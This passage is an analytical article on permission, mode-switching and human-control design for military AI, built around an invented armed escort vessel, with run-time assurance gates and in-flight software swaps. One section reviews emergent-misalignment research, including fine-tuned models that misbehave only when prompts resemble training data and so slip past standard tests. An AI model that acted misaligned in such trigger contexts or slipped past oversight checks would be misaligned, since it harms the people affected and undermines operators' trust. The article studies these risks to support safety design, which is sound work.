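# Human control and permission design for military AI with switchable behaviour modes

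## Modes, permissions and authority in military AI

Some military systems that use artificial intelligence can change how they behave during a mission. An uncrewed patrol boat, for example, might watch shipping, then follow a suspicious vessel, then shoot at an incoming missile. Each activity has its own mode, a named state that fixes which behaviours run and which actions the system may take. The behaviours can come from separate behaviour modules, which are replaceable pieces of software, often trained models, that each produce one kind of behaviour. Changing mode can therefore replace the software in control, change what that software is allowed to do, or do both.

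Permission design for military AI is part of a wider debate about autonomous weapons, which governments have discussed for more than a decade without agreeing on rules specific to them. In November 2026, a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers, ended in Geneva with two more years of talks planned and no binding instrument, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). In the meantime, the ordinary law of war requires attackers, whatever weapon they use, to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions.

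Much of the working vocabulary comes from one national policy, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The department, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, first issued the directive in 2012. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by early September. No report of a finished update had appeared by early December, so although one may exist, the January 2023 wording is the one to work from.

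### Capability, permission and authority

Capability is what the hardware and software can do. Permission is what the system may do under its current settings and operating rules. Authority is the legal right of a person or office to order an action. In public debate about autonomous weapons, people tend to conflate the three, which causes much confusion.

Anduril's Altius drones illustrate the difference between what a weapon can do and what it is permitted to do. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in Just Security, describes a drone that can carry out a whole mission by itself, from search to attack. Yet in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that an operator must make the final call to engage or abort. Because this is a manufacturer's account of its own product, it is modest evidence of practice in the field. If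 the account is accurate, the drone's owner could make it a different sort of weapon by dropping that requirement, without changing the airframe or software.

Something like this may already have happened with the Kargu-2, a Turkish strike drone. Its maker, STM, states that a human operator carries out the strike. A 2021 United Nations report described the drone's possible use in Libya, without a data link to its operator, against convoys and retreating fighters. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously, which STM disputes. If the analysts are right, the change in Libya was in the drone's permission, since nobody has suggested that it needed new abilities to act autonomously.

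Permissions also differ in how strongly they are enforced. Just Security notes that militaries field some weapons as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone", meaning that only an instruction to users keeps the weapon from attacking independently. That instruction does not protect against a software fault or an operator who ignores it under pressure. A designer can instead build the restriction into the machine, so that the weapon will not fire in the wrong mode whatever its targeting software computes. For this, each mode needs a permission level, defined as the set of actions the system may carry out without new human approval.

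Authority comes from law and command. The Department of Defense separately addresses those who "authorize the use of, direct the use of, or operate" these weapons, who may well be three different people. All of them must follow the law of war and the applicable rules of engagement, the orders that set when and against whom a force may use its weapons. The White House memorandum likewise keeps commanders accountable at every level and calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

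Authority and permission can still differ in a working system. A technician who has the password may be able to unlock a weapon he has no authority to use, and a commander with the authority to order an attack may find that the vessel's current mode forbids it. Switching authority connects the two because it is the right to change the mode, and so to change what the system permits. A person or an office may hold it, and designers sometimes give part of it to the machine, for instance so that it can switch to a safer mode when its radio link fails.

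### The three classes of weapon system and the human loop

Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons by the operator's role in choosing targets, not by how sophisticated the technology is. An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous system designed to let operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous weapon system is one that "is intended to only engage" individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. It may find, track and rank potential targets, time the shot and steer itself to impact, as long as the operator still decides what to attack.

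Supervised systems are a kind of autonomous system, so the three categories are not successive levels. An autonomous weapon stays in that class even if a person can stop it with a button.

The Department of Defense defines an autonomous system by what it can do and a semi-autonomous one by what it is meant to do. Read literally, these definitions both cover a drone that can attack alone but always waits for approval. Elsewhere, the department's directive relies more on intention. Its lighter treatment of semi-autonomous weapons covers only those with no mode in which they are meant to function autonomously. A weapon with both kinds of mode counts as autonomous for purposes of approval, even if crews hardly ever use the autonomous one.

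Outside the directive, people mostly describe human control in terms of a loop. A human is "in the loop" when the system cannot attack a target until a person has chosen or approved it. A human is "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Congressional Research Service's briefing paper *Defense Primer* (2026) matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" to supervised ones, and "out of the loop" to fully autonomous ones. Just Security rightly treats the match as a rough one. "Fire and forget" homing missiles, for example, count as semi-autonomous, but the human is in the loop only for the choice of target, and there may be nobody who can call the missile back after launch.

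Having a human in the loop also does not guarantee a considered decision. *'A moral red line'?*, a November 2026 AFP report by Rabechault and Zamora, quotes Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations, who asks what supervision would keep an operator from rubber-stamping the machine's recommendations.

Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, although news reports often assume it does. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, whose meaning can differ between weapons and even between functions of one weapon. The judgment covers how, when, where and why to employ the weapon, and does not require manual control of it.

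When an officer switches a weapon into an autonomous mode, in a chosen place and for a chosen purpose, that decision alone may satisfy the policy's requirement for human judgment. It is then the last human decision before the weapon fires.

American officials have described their practice in stricter terms than the directive uses. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told the press that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The same story reports that targeting doctrine revised in April describes a future shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move the human from in the loop to on the loop. Both statements can be true, since the doctrine is about the future and the official's assurance covers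 only decisions that somebody classes as critical.

France appears to take the opposite position. It insists on a human in the decision loop and rules out lethal autonomous weapons, while allowing "partially autonomous" ones. But Rabechault and Zamora quote a French rear admiral who explains the human role as "appropriate control" by a commander, which varies with the system's criticality and the operational context. The two countries may differ less in practice than in their stated positions.

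### Modes before machine learning

Navies and armies have used switchable permissions for decades, above all in air defence, where a crew may have only seconds to react. Aegis, the combat system that links radar and missiles on many US Navy warships, has settings that range from manual to automatic. In manual operation, the crew orders each engagement. In semi-automatic operation, the system prepares the engagement and a person gives the order to fire. In automatic operation, the system launches at anything that meets criteria the crew set earlier. With Patriot, a ground-based missile system, operators order each launch in semi-automatic operation, while in automatic operation the system fires unless they intervene. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that serves as a ship's last defence, can wait for a sailor's command to fire, or can detect, track and shoot at fast incoming objects by itself.

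In their automatic modes, missile-defence systems such as Patriot are operator-supervised autonomous weapons, although they predate the term. There are good reasons to use these modes, since an operator who had to approve every shot would be too slow to stop a salvo of missiles. But their record is troubling and includes fatal friendly-fire accidents with Patriot in 2003.

Attack weapons with comparable freedom have also existed for decades. Israel's Harpy, a drone that searches for enemy radars and dives into them, dates from the early 1990s. Just Security describes it as arguably autonomous under the American definition.

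### What changes when the modes are trained models

On older air-defence systems, the setting mainly determines who gives the order to fire. Engineers wrote the rules that distinguish a missile from an airliner by measurements such as speed, height and heading, and these rules are largely the same in every setting. Crews can adjust some of them (Aegis crews load different engagement criteria for different waters), but a person can read whatever they load.

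Exchangeable trained models alter this in two ways. First, a change of mode can now replace the system's perception and judgment along with its permissions. Suppose one model, trained to describe shipping, runs while a boat observes, and another, trained to find warships of a certain type, takes over when the boat attacks. The two may classify the same vessel differently, so an operator who has watched the first model label ships correctly all morning has learned little about the second. Second, each model learns its behaviour from training data, so the operator has no written rule to consult. Anews makes the general point that AI can make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict or explain.

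A supplier can also replace a model without renaming the mode, so the operator's screen can show "observe" both before and after an update that changes how the system behaves in that mode. That is why the Congressional Research Service reads the directive as requiring new tests when machine learning changes how a weapon operates.

Where the decision is made may also change. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the software which fuses sensor reports, assigns targets and decides what to strike is itself the weapon system, whether it runs in a munition or commands a whole force from elsewhere. Directive 3000.09 currently excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems, so it might not cover an unarmed boat that picks targets for an armed one.

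The CSIS paper provides only limited evidence about switchable models. None of its cases shows a weapon switching from one trained model to another mid-mission. Its main examples, such as Ukraine's battle-management software Delta, coordinate people and drones, and it reports that a typical strike with a single first-person-view drone still takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to engage. The paper is also inconsistent about how far autonomy has come. It states that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the platform, but later states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

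### An escort vessel with five modes

An invented vessel will serve as the running example. It is an armed, uncrewed surface vessel that escorts a supply ship with sailors aboard. Any numbers attached to it are illustrative. It has five modes:

| Mode | What the vessel may do without new approval | Closest class in Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Transit | Steer, avoid collisions and keep its place beside the supply ship | None: no use of force |
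| Observe | Search the surrounding sea and air with its sensors and report what it finds | None: no use of force |
| Track and propose | Follow contacts, rank them and propose targets to an operator | Semi-autonomous |
| Defend | Shoot at incoming missiles and drones while an operator supervises | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Strike | Select and attack vessels of a listed class inside a marked area | Autonomous |

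Defend and strike are both high-permission modes, in which the system may use force or act irreversibly without approval of each action, but they have little else in common. Defend mode does roughly what Phalanx has done for years, against uncrewed targets, while strike mode searches for crewed ships. The directive has a less demanding approval process for supervised weapons that protect crewed platforms or autonomous vessels as defend mode does.

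Under the Department of Defense glossary, strike mode is autonomous rather than semi-autonomous, even though a human chose the class of vessel and drew the area on the chart. The glossary defines a "specific target group" as a discrete group, such as a particular flotilla, and excludes a general class or a specific type of target. An operator who approves attacks on boats of a certain type, rather than on four particular boats, therefore leaves the selection of targets to the machine. If someone ashore can watch and call off each attack, strike mode becomes operator-supervised but is still autonomous.

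The division between human and machine decisions can shift even when a system stays in the same mode. Just Security describes a brigade sending a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks, seen from the air 20 minutes earlier, that scatters before the swarm arrives. The article finds the directive unclear on whether the swarm may then search for the tanks one by one, and suggests that doing so would arguably break the chain of human judgment. The same thing could happen at sea in track-and-propose mode if an operator approved an attack on a flotilla that then dispersed among fishing boats.

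It is hard to establish whether any navy has a counterpart to strike mode in service. The Congressional Research Service points out that US policy does not prohibit such weapons, and senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed them. Just Security interprets the policy as authorising no offensive, fully autonomous weapon at present, but mentions Project Whiplash, a reported effort to build autonomous armed jet skis. Rabechault and Zamora write that analysts have noted autonomous weapons in Russian attacks on Ukraine and American attacks on Iran. They name neither the weapons nor the analysts, so the claim about Iran in particular needs better support.

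An uncrewed vessel that depends on a radio link is of little use once an enemy jams the link. A mode that lets the vessel keep fighting alone makes it more valuable to its owner but also more dangerous to everyone else. Anyone who builds or evaluates the escort faces three questions. How should the software be structured so that a fault in the observing model cannot fire a missile? Who may switch the vessel between modes, and should moving up to strike require a more senior person than moving down to observe? Once the vessel is in defend or strike, what limits should apply, such as a time limit, a geographic boundary, a maximum number of shots, or a working link to someone who can call it off?

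## Building the system from separate behaviour modules

If the observing software on the escort vessel mistakes a ferry for a warship, the worst result should be a wrong label on an operator's screen. But if the observing model can send a message that triggers the missile launcher, a fault in the model can kill people, whatever the mode is called. The usual remedy is to divide the software into parts with narrow jobs and route all weapon commands through one of them. That part should be simple enough for a person to check line by line.

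### The path from module to launcher

A behaviour module takes in sensor data and produces proposals, such as a course, a label for a contact or a request to fire. The escort might have one module for keeping its place beside the supply ship, another for describing shipping and another for shooting down missiles. None should connect directly to the launcher.

The selector decides which module is in control. It stores the current mode, connects the matching module to the rudder and engines, and handles requests to change modes. The gate sits between the selector and the machinery. It checks each command against the current mode's permission level and blocks any that are not allowed. In observe mode, the gate blocks every command to fire, so it does not need to identify the target.

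The selector and the gate should be separate, even though both depend on the mode. If the selector connects the strike module by mistake while the vessel is meant to be observing, a separate gate still blocks the shot, provided that it reads the mode from its own protected record. If the gate instead infers the mode from whichever module is in control, the same fault causes it to allow the shot.

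The safety monitor tracks the condition of the whole vessel, including its position, its speed, the age of its sensor data and the state of its radio link. When something goes wrong, it starts the change to a fallback mode. The gate alone would miss some of these problems. For example, a current can carry the vessel out of its permitted area without any module issuing a forbidden command.

The log records requests, mode changes, module versions, sensor data and commands, on storage that the modules cannot alter. It should include the commands that the gate blocked. If a module sends forty fire commands a day in observe mode and the gate blocks them all, the vessel will appear to work normally. The log is the only place to find the defect before somebody switches to a mode that allows the command.

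### Simplex and run-time assurance

Engineers were backing up complicated software with simpler software long before today's AI. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha published a paper on the Simplex architecture. In this design, a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified runs the system, and a simple, verified controller takes over when the first one approaches an unsafe state. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes this as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

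For example, a system can let an untrusted program sort a list, check the result, and, if it is wrong, sort the list again with a slow method proved correct. The final answer is right however bad the untrusted program is. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides on Sha's paper, Foo stresses that reliability comes from the simple core, and that spreading effort over several different components can reduce a system's reliability as well as increase it. By that reasoning, a second AI model that votes on the first one's targets is a poor substitute for a gate.

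*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) surveys the wider family of such designs. The main controller can be a neural network, a person or any other source of commands that engineers cannot fully verify. In one example, the controller was a student pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016, during a turn at nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

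At each instant, a mechanism of the Simplex type takes the current state *x* and the command that the main controller has issued, *u*<sub>des</sub>. It uses a model of the vehicle's motion, *F*, to predict the next state, and checks whether that state lies in a safe set *S*. The command that actually reaches the machinery, *u*<sub>act</sub>, is then:

*u*<sub>act</sub> = *u*<sub>des</sub> if *F*(*x*, *u*<sub>des</sub>) is in *S*; otherwise *u*<sub>act</sub> = *u*<sub>b</sub>, the backup command.

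The safe set is smaller than the set of states that break no rule. Suppose the escort must not cross a certain line. If it approaches at speed *v* from a distance *d* and can slow down at a rate *a*, it can stop in time only if *v*² ≤ 2*ad*. For example, if it is moving at 10 metres per second and can slow down at 0.25 metres per second squared, it needs 200 metres to stop. At 150 metres it has broken no rule, but no command can keep it from crossing. Hobbs and colleagues make the same point with a car travelling at 100 miles an hour, two feet from a wall.

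For complicated vehicles, engineers often cannot work out the whole safe set beforehand. The onboard computer can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the predicted state and check that it ends somewhere safe without breaking a rule on the way. This only works if the predictions are accurate, and they get worse as the manoeuvre gets longer.

Run-time assurance is attractive for a system with exchangeable AI modules because the safety proof does not depend on the main controller. Engineers can replace that controller without repeating the proof, although Hobbs and colleagues warn that engineers still need some confidence in the controller. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls run-time assurance the most likely near-term path to certifying advanced control systems, until someone can prove the properties of neural networks directly.

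Designers must also decide when the main controller regains control. In an unlatched design, this happens as soon as the danger passes, which can make the system switch back and forth at the boundary. A latched design keeps the backup in control until a further condition is met, such as a fixed time passing or a human decision. For weapons, a latched design with a human release is clearly better, because a vessel that can re-enter strike mode by itself a second after leaving it has barely been restricted.

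Nearly all the evidence for run-time assurance comes from steering, where a backup controller can correct a bad course. Once a missile has left the launcher, it may be too late for a correction. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that blends the pilot's command with a safe manoeuvre, whose share rises from 0 to 1 as the aircraft nears a limit. In fourteen test scenarios over five flights on the X-62A, a modified F-16, the filter kept the aircraft within its limits on g-force, altitude and area even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. A human was flying, so the tests do not show how well the filter works with an AI pilot. A launch cannot be blended in this way because it cannot be partly carried out, so a weapons gate has to allow or block each shot before it is fired.

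It is also harder to say what the backup should be. Holding fire is nearly always the safe choice in strike mode, but in defend mode it may lead to the deaths of sailors on the supply ship. The designers of Auto GCAS had a milder version of this problem, and ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. They had good reason to rank avoiding interference above preventing collisions, since one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The escort's crew will also look for a way round the gate if it blocks good defensive shots. Whoever writes the rules must therefore decide how many good shots they are willing to block to stop a bad one.

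Safety rules can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe aircraft systems that deal with the most urgent danger first, so an aircraft may leave its permitted area to avoid hitting the ground. The escort might likewise have to leave its strike area to avoid a collision. If it does, the gate should block its weapons until it returns.

### One switch from request to completion

Suppose the escort is in track-and-propose mode. An operator has just approved an attack on a hostile boat when the radar picks up incoming drones, and the operator asks for defend mode. The following sketch shows how the switch could work. Public accounts of real switches, including those of the aircraft discussed below, do not explain how tracks or targets pass from one program to another.

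The request should state both the mode the operator wants and the mode the operator thinks is active. The selector rejects the request if the vessel is in a different mode from the one the operator thinks is active, if the sender is not authorised to make the change, or if the message is too old. It then starts the defence module with its outputs disconnected, confirms that the module is the approved version and checks that it is receiving fresh radar data. If the onboard computer has enough capacity, it is better to keep the module running in the background, because loading a large model during a drone attack takes seconds, which may be too long to protect the supply ship.

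During the changeover, the gate allows only what both modes allow, so the vessel can steer and avoid collisions but cannot open fire. This leaves a gap in the defence, and the designers need to know how long it lasts.

When the system switches modules, the old module passes on its tracks, which are running estimates of where each contact is and where it is heading. Position, speed, margin of error and time of last measurement can carry over. Labels are less certain to transfer well, because two models with different training may apply "warship" to different things. The new module should therefore classify each contact afresh and treat the inherited label as one more piece of evidence. The modules must also share one set of contact numbers. Otherwise, an order to spare contact 17, a hospital ship, could apply to a different vessel after the switch.

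When the system switches modes, restrictions should generally stay in force and permissions should lapse. The order to spare the hospital ship still applies. The approval to attack the boat lapses because defend mode covers only missiles and drones, and an operator who still wants that attack must return to the earlier mode and approve it again. Crews will find it irritating to lose a valid approval at a busy moment, but if the approval carried over, a new module could apply it to the wrong boat.

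Unfinished actions are harder to handle. Suppose the vessel has fired one of two missiles at the boat. The gate can cancel the second, but if the first needs guidance from the vessel, something has to keep guiding it or tell it to abort. The old module cannot do that after the selector has disconnected it, so guidance belongs in a separate function that keeps running through mode changes. Before completing the switch, the selector should check that every action still in progress has a component responsible for it.

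Finally, the selector connects the new module, the gate loads the permissions for defend mode, and each reports the mode it is in. The operator's screen changes only when the two reports match. If they differ, or if the process takes too long, the vessel enters its fallback mode and the log records the reason.

Reviewers can check such a sequence against the four ways a command can be unsafe listed in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022), a hazard analysis from the Air Force Research Laboratory. A command may come in the wrong situation, fail to come when the system needs it, come too early or too late, or last for the wrong length of time. A reviewer who asks only whether the vessel could enter defend mode by mistake covers just the first of these. The vessel could also enter the mode before the tracks have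 arrived, or remain in it long after the last drone has gone.

### Three ways to make modes from trained models

So far, each mode has had its own model, but sharing one model between modes takes fewer resources. One large model can serve several modes if the selector changes its instructions or loads a different adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the model's behaviour. Alternatively, the same unmodified model can run in every mode while the gate changes what its outputs can do.

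| Method | Cost | Leakage of behaviour between modes | What an inspector can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | Highest: each needs its own training, storage and tests | Low, though models that share training data or an ancestor can share faults | Which model files are on board, and that a given file is absent |
| One model with different adapters or instructions | Low: one large model and small additions | High, because every mode uses the same underlying weights | The adapter file or the text of the instruction, but not all the behaviour that results |
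| One model behind a gate | Lowest for the model, plus the work of building and proving the gate | Complete inside the model, but the gate stops forbidden commands | The gate's rules, and how it responds to test commands |

With separate models, an inspector can confirm that a vessel cannot load the strike model by checking that its file is not on board, without understanding how the model works. This advantage shrinks if both models are on board and only the selector determines which one runs. It shrinks further if the supplier made both by adjusting one general-purpose model, because a flaw in the original may appear in both.

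Instructions are the weakest of these methods because an instruction not to propose targets is one more input to the model, and other inputs can outweigh it. An adapter is more robust because it changes the model's computation, but it leaves the base model's weights unchanged. An inspector can confirm that the correct adapter is in place and still not know how the adapter and base model together will handle a contact unlike any in the tests.

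A gate over a single model protects well against unauthorised action but much less against bad advice, because it blocks commands and does not filter information. Suppose the escort runs one model, trained for attack, in observe mode. The gate will stop every attempt to fire, but the model may still label too many fishing boats as hostile, and the operator who reads those labels may later approve a strike. For the escort, the sensible design is a gate combined with separate models for observing and attacking, if the navy can afford them.

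AI companies now do something similar to these methods commercially by offering the same model with different safeguards to different users. A safeguard resembles a gate if it is a filter around the model, and is more like an adapter if it is part of the model's training or instructions. In either case, evaluators learn little about the version a military customer receives by testing the version with the tightest safeguards.

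### When narrow training changes the whole model

Much of the worry about leakage comes from research on emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on a small, specialised set of examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

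Later work has confirmed the effect and narrowed it. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original team's most striking figure, about 20% misaligned answers, came from eight questions the team had picked afterwards for interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the figure was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then compared the results of training 12 open models on secure and insecure code, twice each with different random starting points. Only two became misaligned both times, and both had more than 200 billion parameters.

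They also found that the models usually learned the coding task before they went wrong in other ways. In five of the seven training runs that showed the effect, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. This is encouraging if the supplier is careful, but less so for a buyer who cannot tell when the supplier stopped training.

Using adapters does not avoid emergent misalignment, since Schreiber and Goldstein used them for all their open models. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier work in which an adapter of the smallest possible kind caused it. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, say it can be hard to detect from the training data alone.

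Dubiński and colleagues showed that inspectors could miss misbehaviour that appears only when a prompt resembles the training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions, but it gave some when the same questions had a maritime theme. When a user felt bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of replies were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. In another experiment, they trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The models could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt had features of code.

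These experiments are small and artificial, as their authors say, but they are directly relevant to modes built from adapters. If an adapter for strike mode has side effects, they may appear only in situations that resemble its training data. For the escort, those situations occur at sea and near possible targets, so a general safety test ashore might not reveal the side effects.

In 2026, *Emergent misalignment and the Anthropic dispute*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applied this research to military AI. It followed a dispute between the Department of War and the AI company Anthropic over two contract limits, on mass domestic surveillance and on fully autonomous weapons. The post argues that training frontier models for either purpose creates a significant risk of emergent misalignment. It includes a small experiment with a 6.9-billion-parameter model and three sets of 3,000 training examples.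 The original model gave misaligned answers 0.25% of the time. This rate rose to 11.25% after training on examples that strongly disregarded privacy, but did not change after training on a milder privacy set. It was zero after training on examples of rash autonomous action.

So the post's evidence does not support its claim about autonomous weapons. The post acknowledges that its tests covered autonomous activity in general and included no weapons data. The privacy result also shows less than it seems to, because the training examples were wrong or harmful advice to users, which an intelligence agency would not want from a surveillance model. The null result is weak evidence too, because in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments the effect was consistent only in models more than thirty times as large.

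*Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), makes a more careful version of the argument. It argues that national security work requires secrecy, deception and force in authorised contexts "without those behaviors bleeding into unauthorized ones", and that this is a meaningfully harder problem than training a model to be helpful and honest everywhere. That seems right, but the argument relies on research on civilian models, and the paper reports no experiment of its own on military training.

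Nobody seems to have tested whether training on lawful military tasks has the same effect as training on misconduct. There are reasons to doubt that it does. In Betley's original study, a model trained to write insecure code for a user who wanted it for teaching did not become broadly misaligned, which suggests that the apparent purpose of the behaviour matters. But Dubiński and colleagues later found that a similar model did misbehave when the prompt resembled its training. The findings also come from language models answering questions, so they apply most naturally to a model that plans missions or advises an operator. It is unknown whether they extend to a network that only sorts radar echoes into types of ship. Still, the uncertainty counts against sharing one language model between observe and strike modes.

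### Changing the software in flight

Public accounts describe in some detail how two American aircraft changed AI software in flight. The first was the X-62A, the modified F-16 on which Singletary and colleagues later tested their filter. In December 2022 developers loaded AI agents onto it for a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, according to the agency's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The aircraft made 21 test flights up to September 2023, some of them dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that the two pilots in the X-62A's cockpit switched between AI agents to compare them and never had to take over the flying.

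Besides switching between agents, these pilots could disengage the AI independently, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place. The aircraft also has automatic safety trips, which turn off the experimental controller and restore ordinary F-16 handling if a test leaves a restricted range of flight. In Hobbs and colleagues' 2022 analysis of a hypothetical test flight, the filter on the neural network's commands is the first layer of run-time assurance, the trips are the second, and the safety pilot is the last. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory says the trips let the team update agents and fly them again within hours. This is the benefit of Simplex in practice, since a fixed, trusted layer makes it easier to change the untrusted one. An uncrewed vessel has no safety pilot, however, so something else must provide the last layer.

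The second aircraft is the YFQ-44A, an uncrewed fighter that Anduril is developing for the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme. Anduril's February 2026 press release, *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software*, describes a flight that used software from two suppliers. The aircraft took off and flew autonomously to a set point, where Shield AI's program, Hivemind, came on and completed a series of tests. Anduril's own program, Lattice, then took over and completed the same tests before the aircraft landed.

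Both programs are mission autonomy software, which turns a pilot's basic directions into complex action. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* distinguishes this from flight autonomy software, which handles take-off, landing and keeping to a path. The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned standard that contractors' mission software must follow, allows the exchange. It separates the mission software from the airframe, so one company's program can run on another's aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's announcement, *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*, presents the standard chiefly as a way to avoid dependence on a single supplier. It does not describe any rules on permissions or on who may change the software during a mission.

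It is also unclear who switched the software on this flight. Anduril wrote that Hivemind "was activated" and that "Anduril was able to seamlessly switch" to Lattice. That suggests company staff made the decision, but it could mean a command from the ground or a point in a programmed plan. The account of an earlier flight by General Atomics' rival YFQ-42A is clearer. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026), the software was activated from a ground console, and a human operator then sent commands for more than four hours.

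The YFQ-44A flight showed that two companies' programs could take turns on one aircraft without landing. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI's Hivemind and Anduril's Lattice AIs* (2026) mentions earlier tests of such an exchange on another drone, the MQ-20, between Hivemind and a government-owned program. The YFQ-44A switched programs after Hivemind had finished its tests, so nothing suggests that Lattice had to take over a pursuit or a half-complete attack. Both programs did the same tasks, and no one has reported that the permissions changed with the software. Anduril said that work with weapons, several aircraft together and crewed fighters was still to come.

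Almost everything known about the flight comes from the two companies, which both sell the software involved. There is no reason to doubt that the switch took place. But "seamlessly" is Anduril's word, and neither company has published how long it took, what state passed between the programs or what would have happened if Lattice had failed to start.

### Why the gate belongs outside the model

Training that changes the learned model could also change a gate inside it, and the research on fine-tuning suggests that ordinary tests might miss the change. A gate outside the model can be a short program with fixed rules that runs on its own processor and has the only connection to the launcher. Engineers can test it with every kind of command, and it stays the same when a supplier replaces the module behind it.

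The gate works best for rules it can check from its own information. It can count shots, read a clock and look up the current mode. With its own navigation receiver, it can also check whether the vessel is inside the marked area. A badly trained or even hostile module can't change the results of these checks.

Target type is harder to check. Strike mode permits attacks on vessels of a listed class, so the gate must determine whether a contact belongs to that class. If it relies on the strike model for this, it is checking the model's request against the model's own classification, and it will pass any ferry the model has labelled as a warship. Sha's approach works well for sorting because checking that a list is sorted is much easier than sorting it, but checking that a distant shape is a warship is about as hard as recognising one.

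Run-time assurance has a similar weakness when its sensors fail. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a faulty navigation unit, which could lead Auto GCAS to roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. They recommend checks for missing signals, stale data and values outside a reasonable range. Such checks would catch a dead radar or a ship that appears to travel at 300 knots, but they would miss the ferry because its speed is reasonable for a warship.

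A second source of evidence helps if it is independent of the first. The gate might compare the model's label with the contact's length on radar, or with the identity that civilian ships broadcast by radio, and refuse to fire when they conflict. Another neural network using the same camera would add much less, because fog or a decoy could fool both. Even the better checks can only rule out some mistakes, since an enemy can switch off a radio beacon or fake one. Unlike in observe mode, where the ferry is safe without being identified, its safety in strike mode depends on a person or system identifying it correctly.

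## Setting what each mode may do

A gate can enforce only rules that somebody has written down. For a vessel with several modes, a permission table is a convenient way to write them, with possible actions down the side and modes across the top. Each cell shows whether the vessel may take that action in that mode by itself, only with a person's approval, or not at all.

The table covers each function separately because a system can be autonomous in some functions and not in others. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025), a paper from the US National Defense University, warns against calling a whole system autonomous when only a few of its functions are. It asks designers to state which functions are autonomous, within what limits, and how those limits will work in practice.

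### Rating the actions

Most of what the escort vessel can do falls into seven classes of action: moving, sensing, transmitting, tracking, proposing a target, jamming and firing. How much freedom the AI should have in each class depends on whether anyone can undo the action, how much harm it could do, and how long a person has to decide.

| Action class | Can anyone undo it? | Possible harm | Time for a human decision |
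|---|---|---|---|
| Move | Usually, unless the vessel hits something | Collision, or an approach that looks like an attack | Seconds near other ships, otherwise minutes |
| Sense | Yes, though using radar reveals the vessel's position | Low | Usually ample |
| Transmit | No, because nobody can recall a message once it arrives | A false report may lead another unit to attack | Usually minutes |
| Track | Yes | Low, though people on a followed ship may feel threatened | Minutes |
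| Propose a target | Yes, until an operator acts on it | Deaths, if the operator approves a mistake | Usually minutes |
| Jam | The signal stops at once, but a lost distress call stays lost | Bystanders lose radio or navigation | Seconds against a drone |
| Fire | No | Deaths | Seconds against a missile, minutes or more against most ships |

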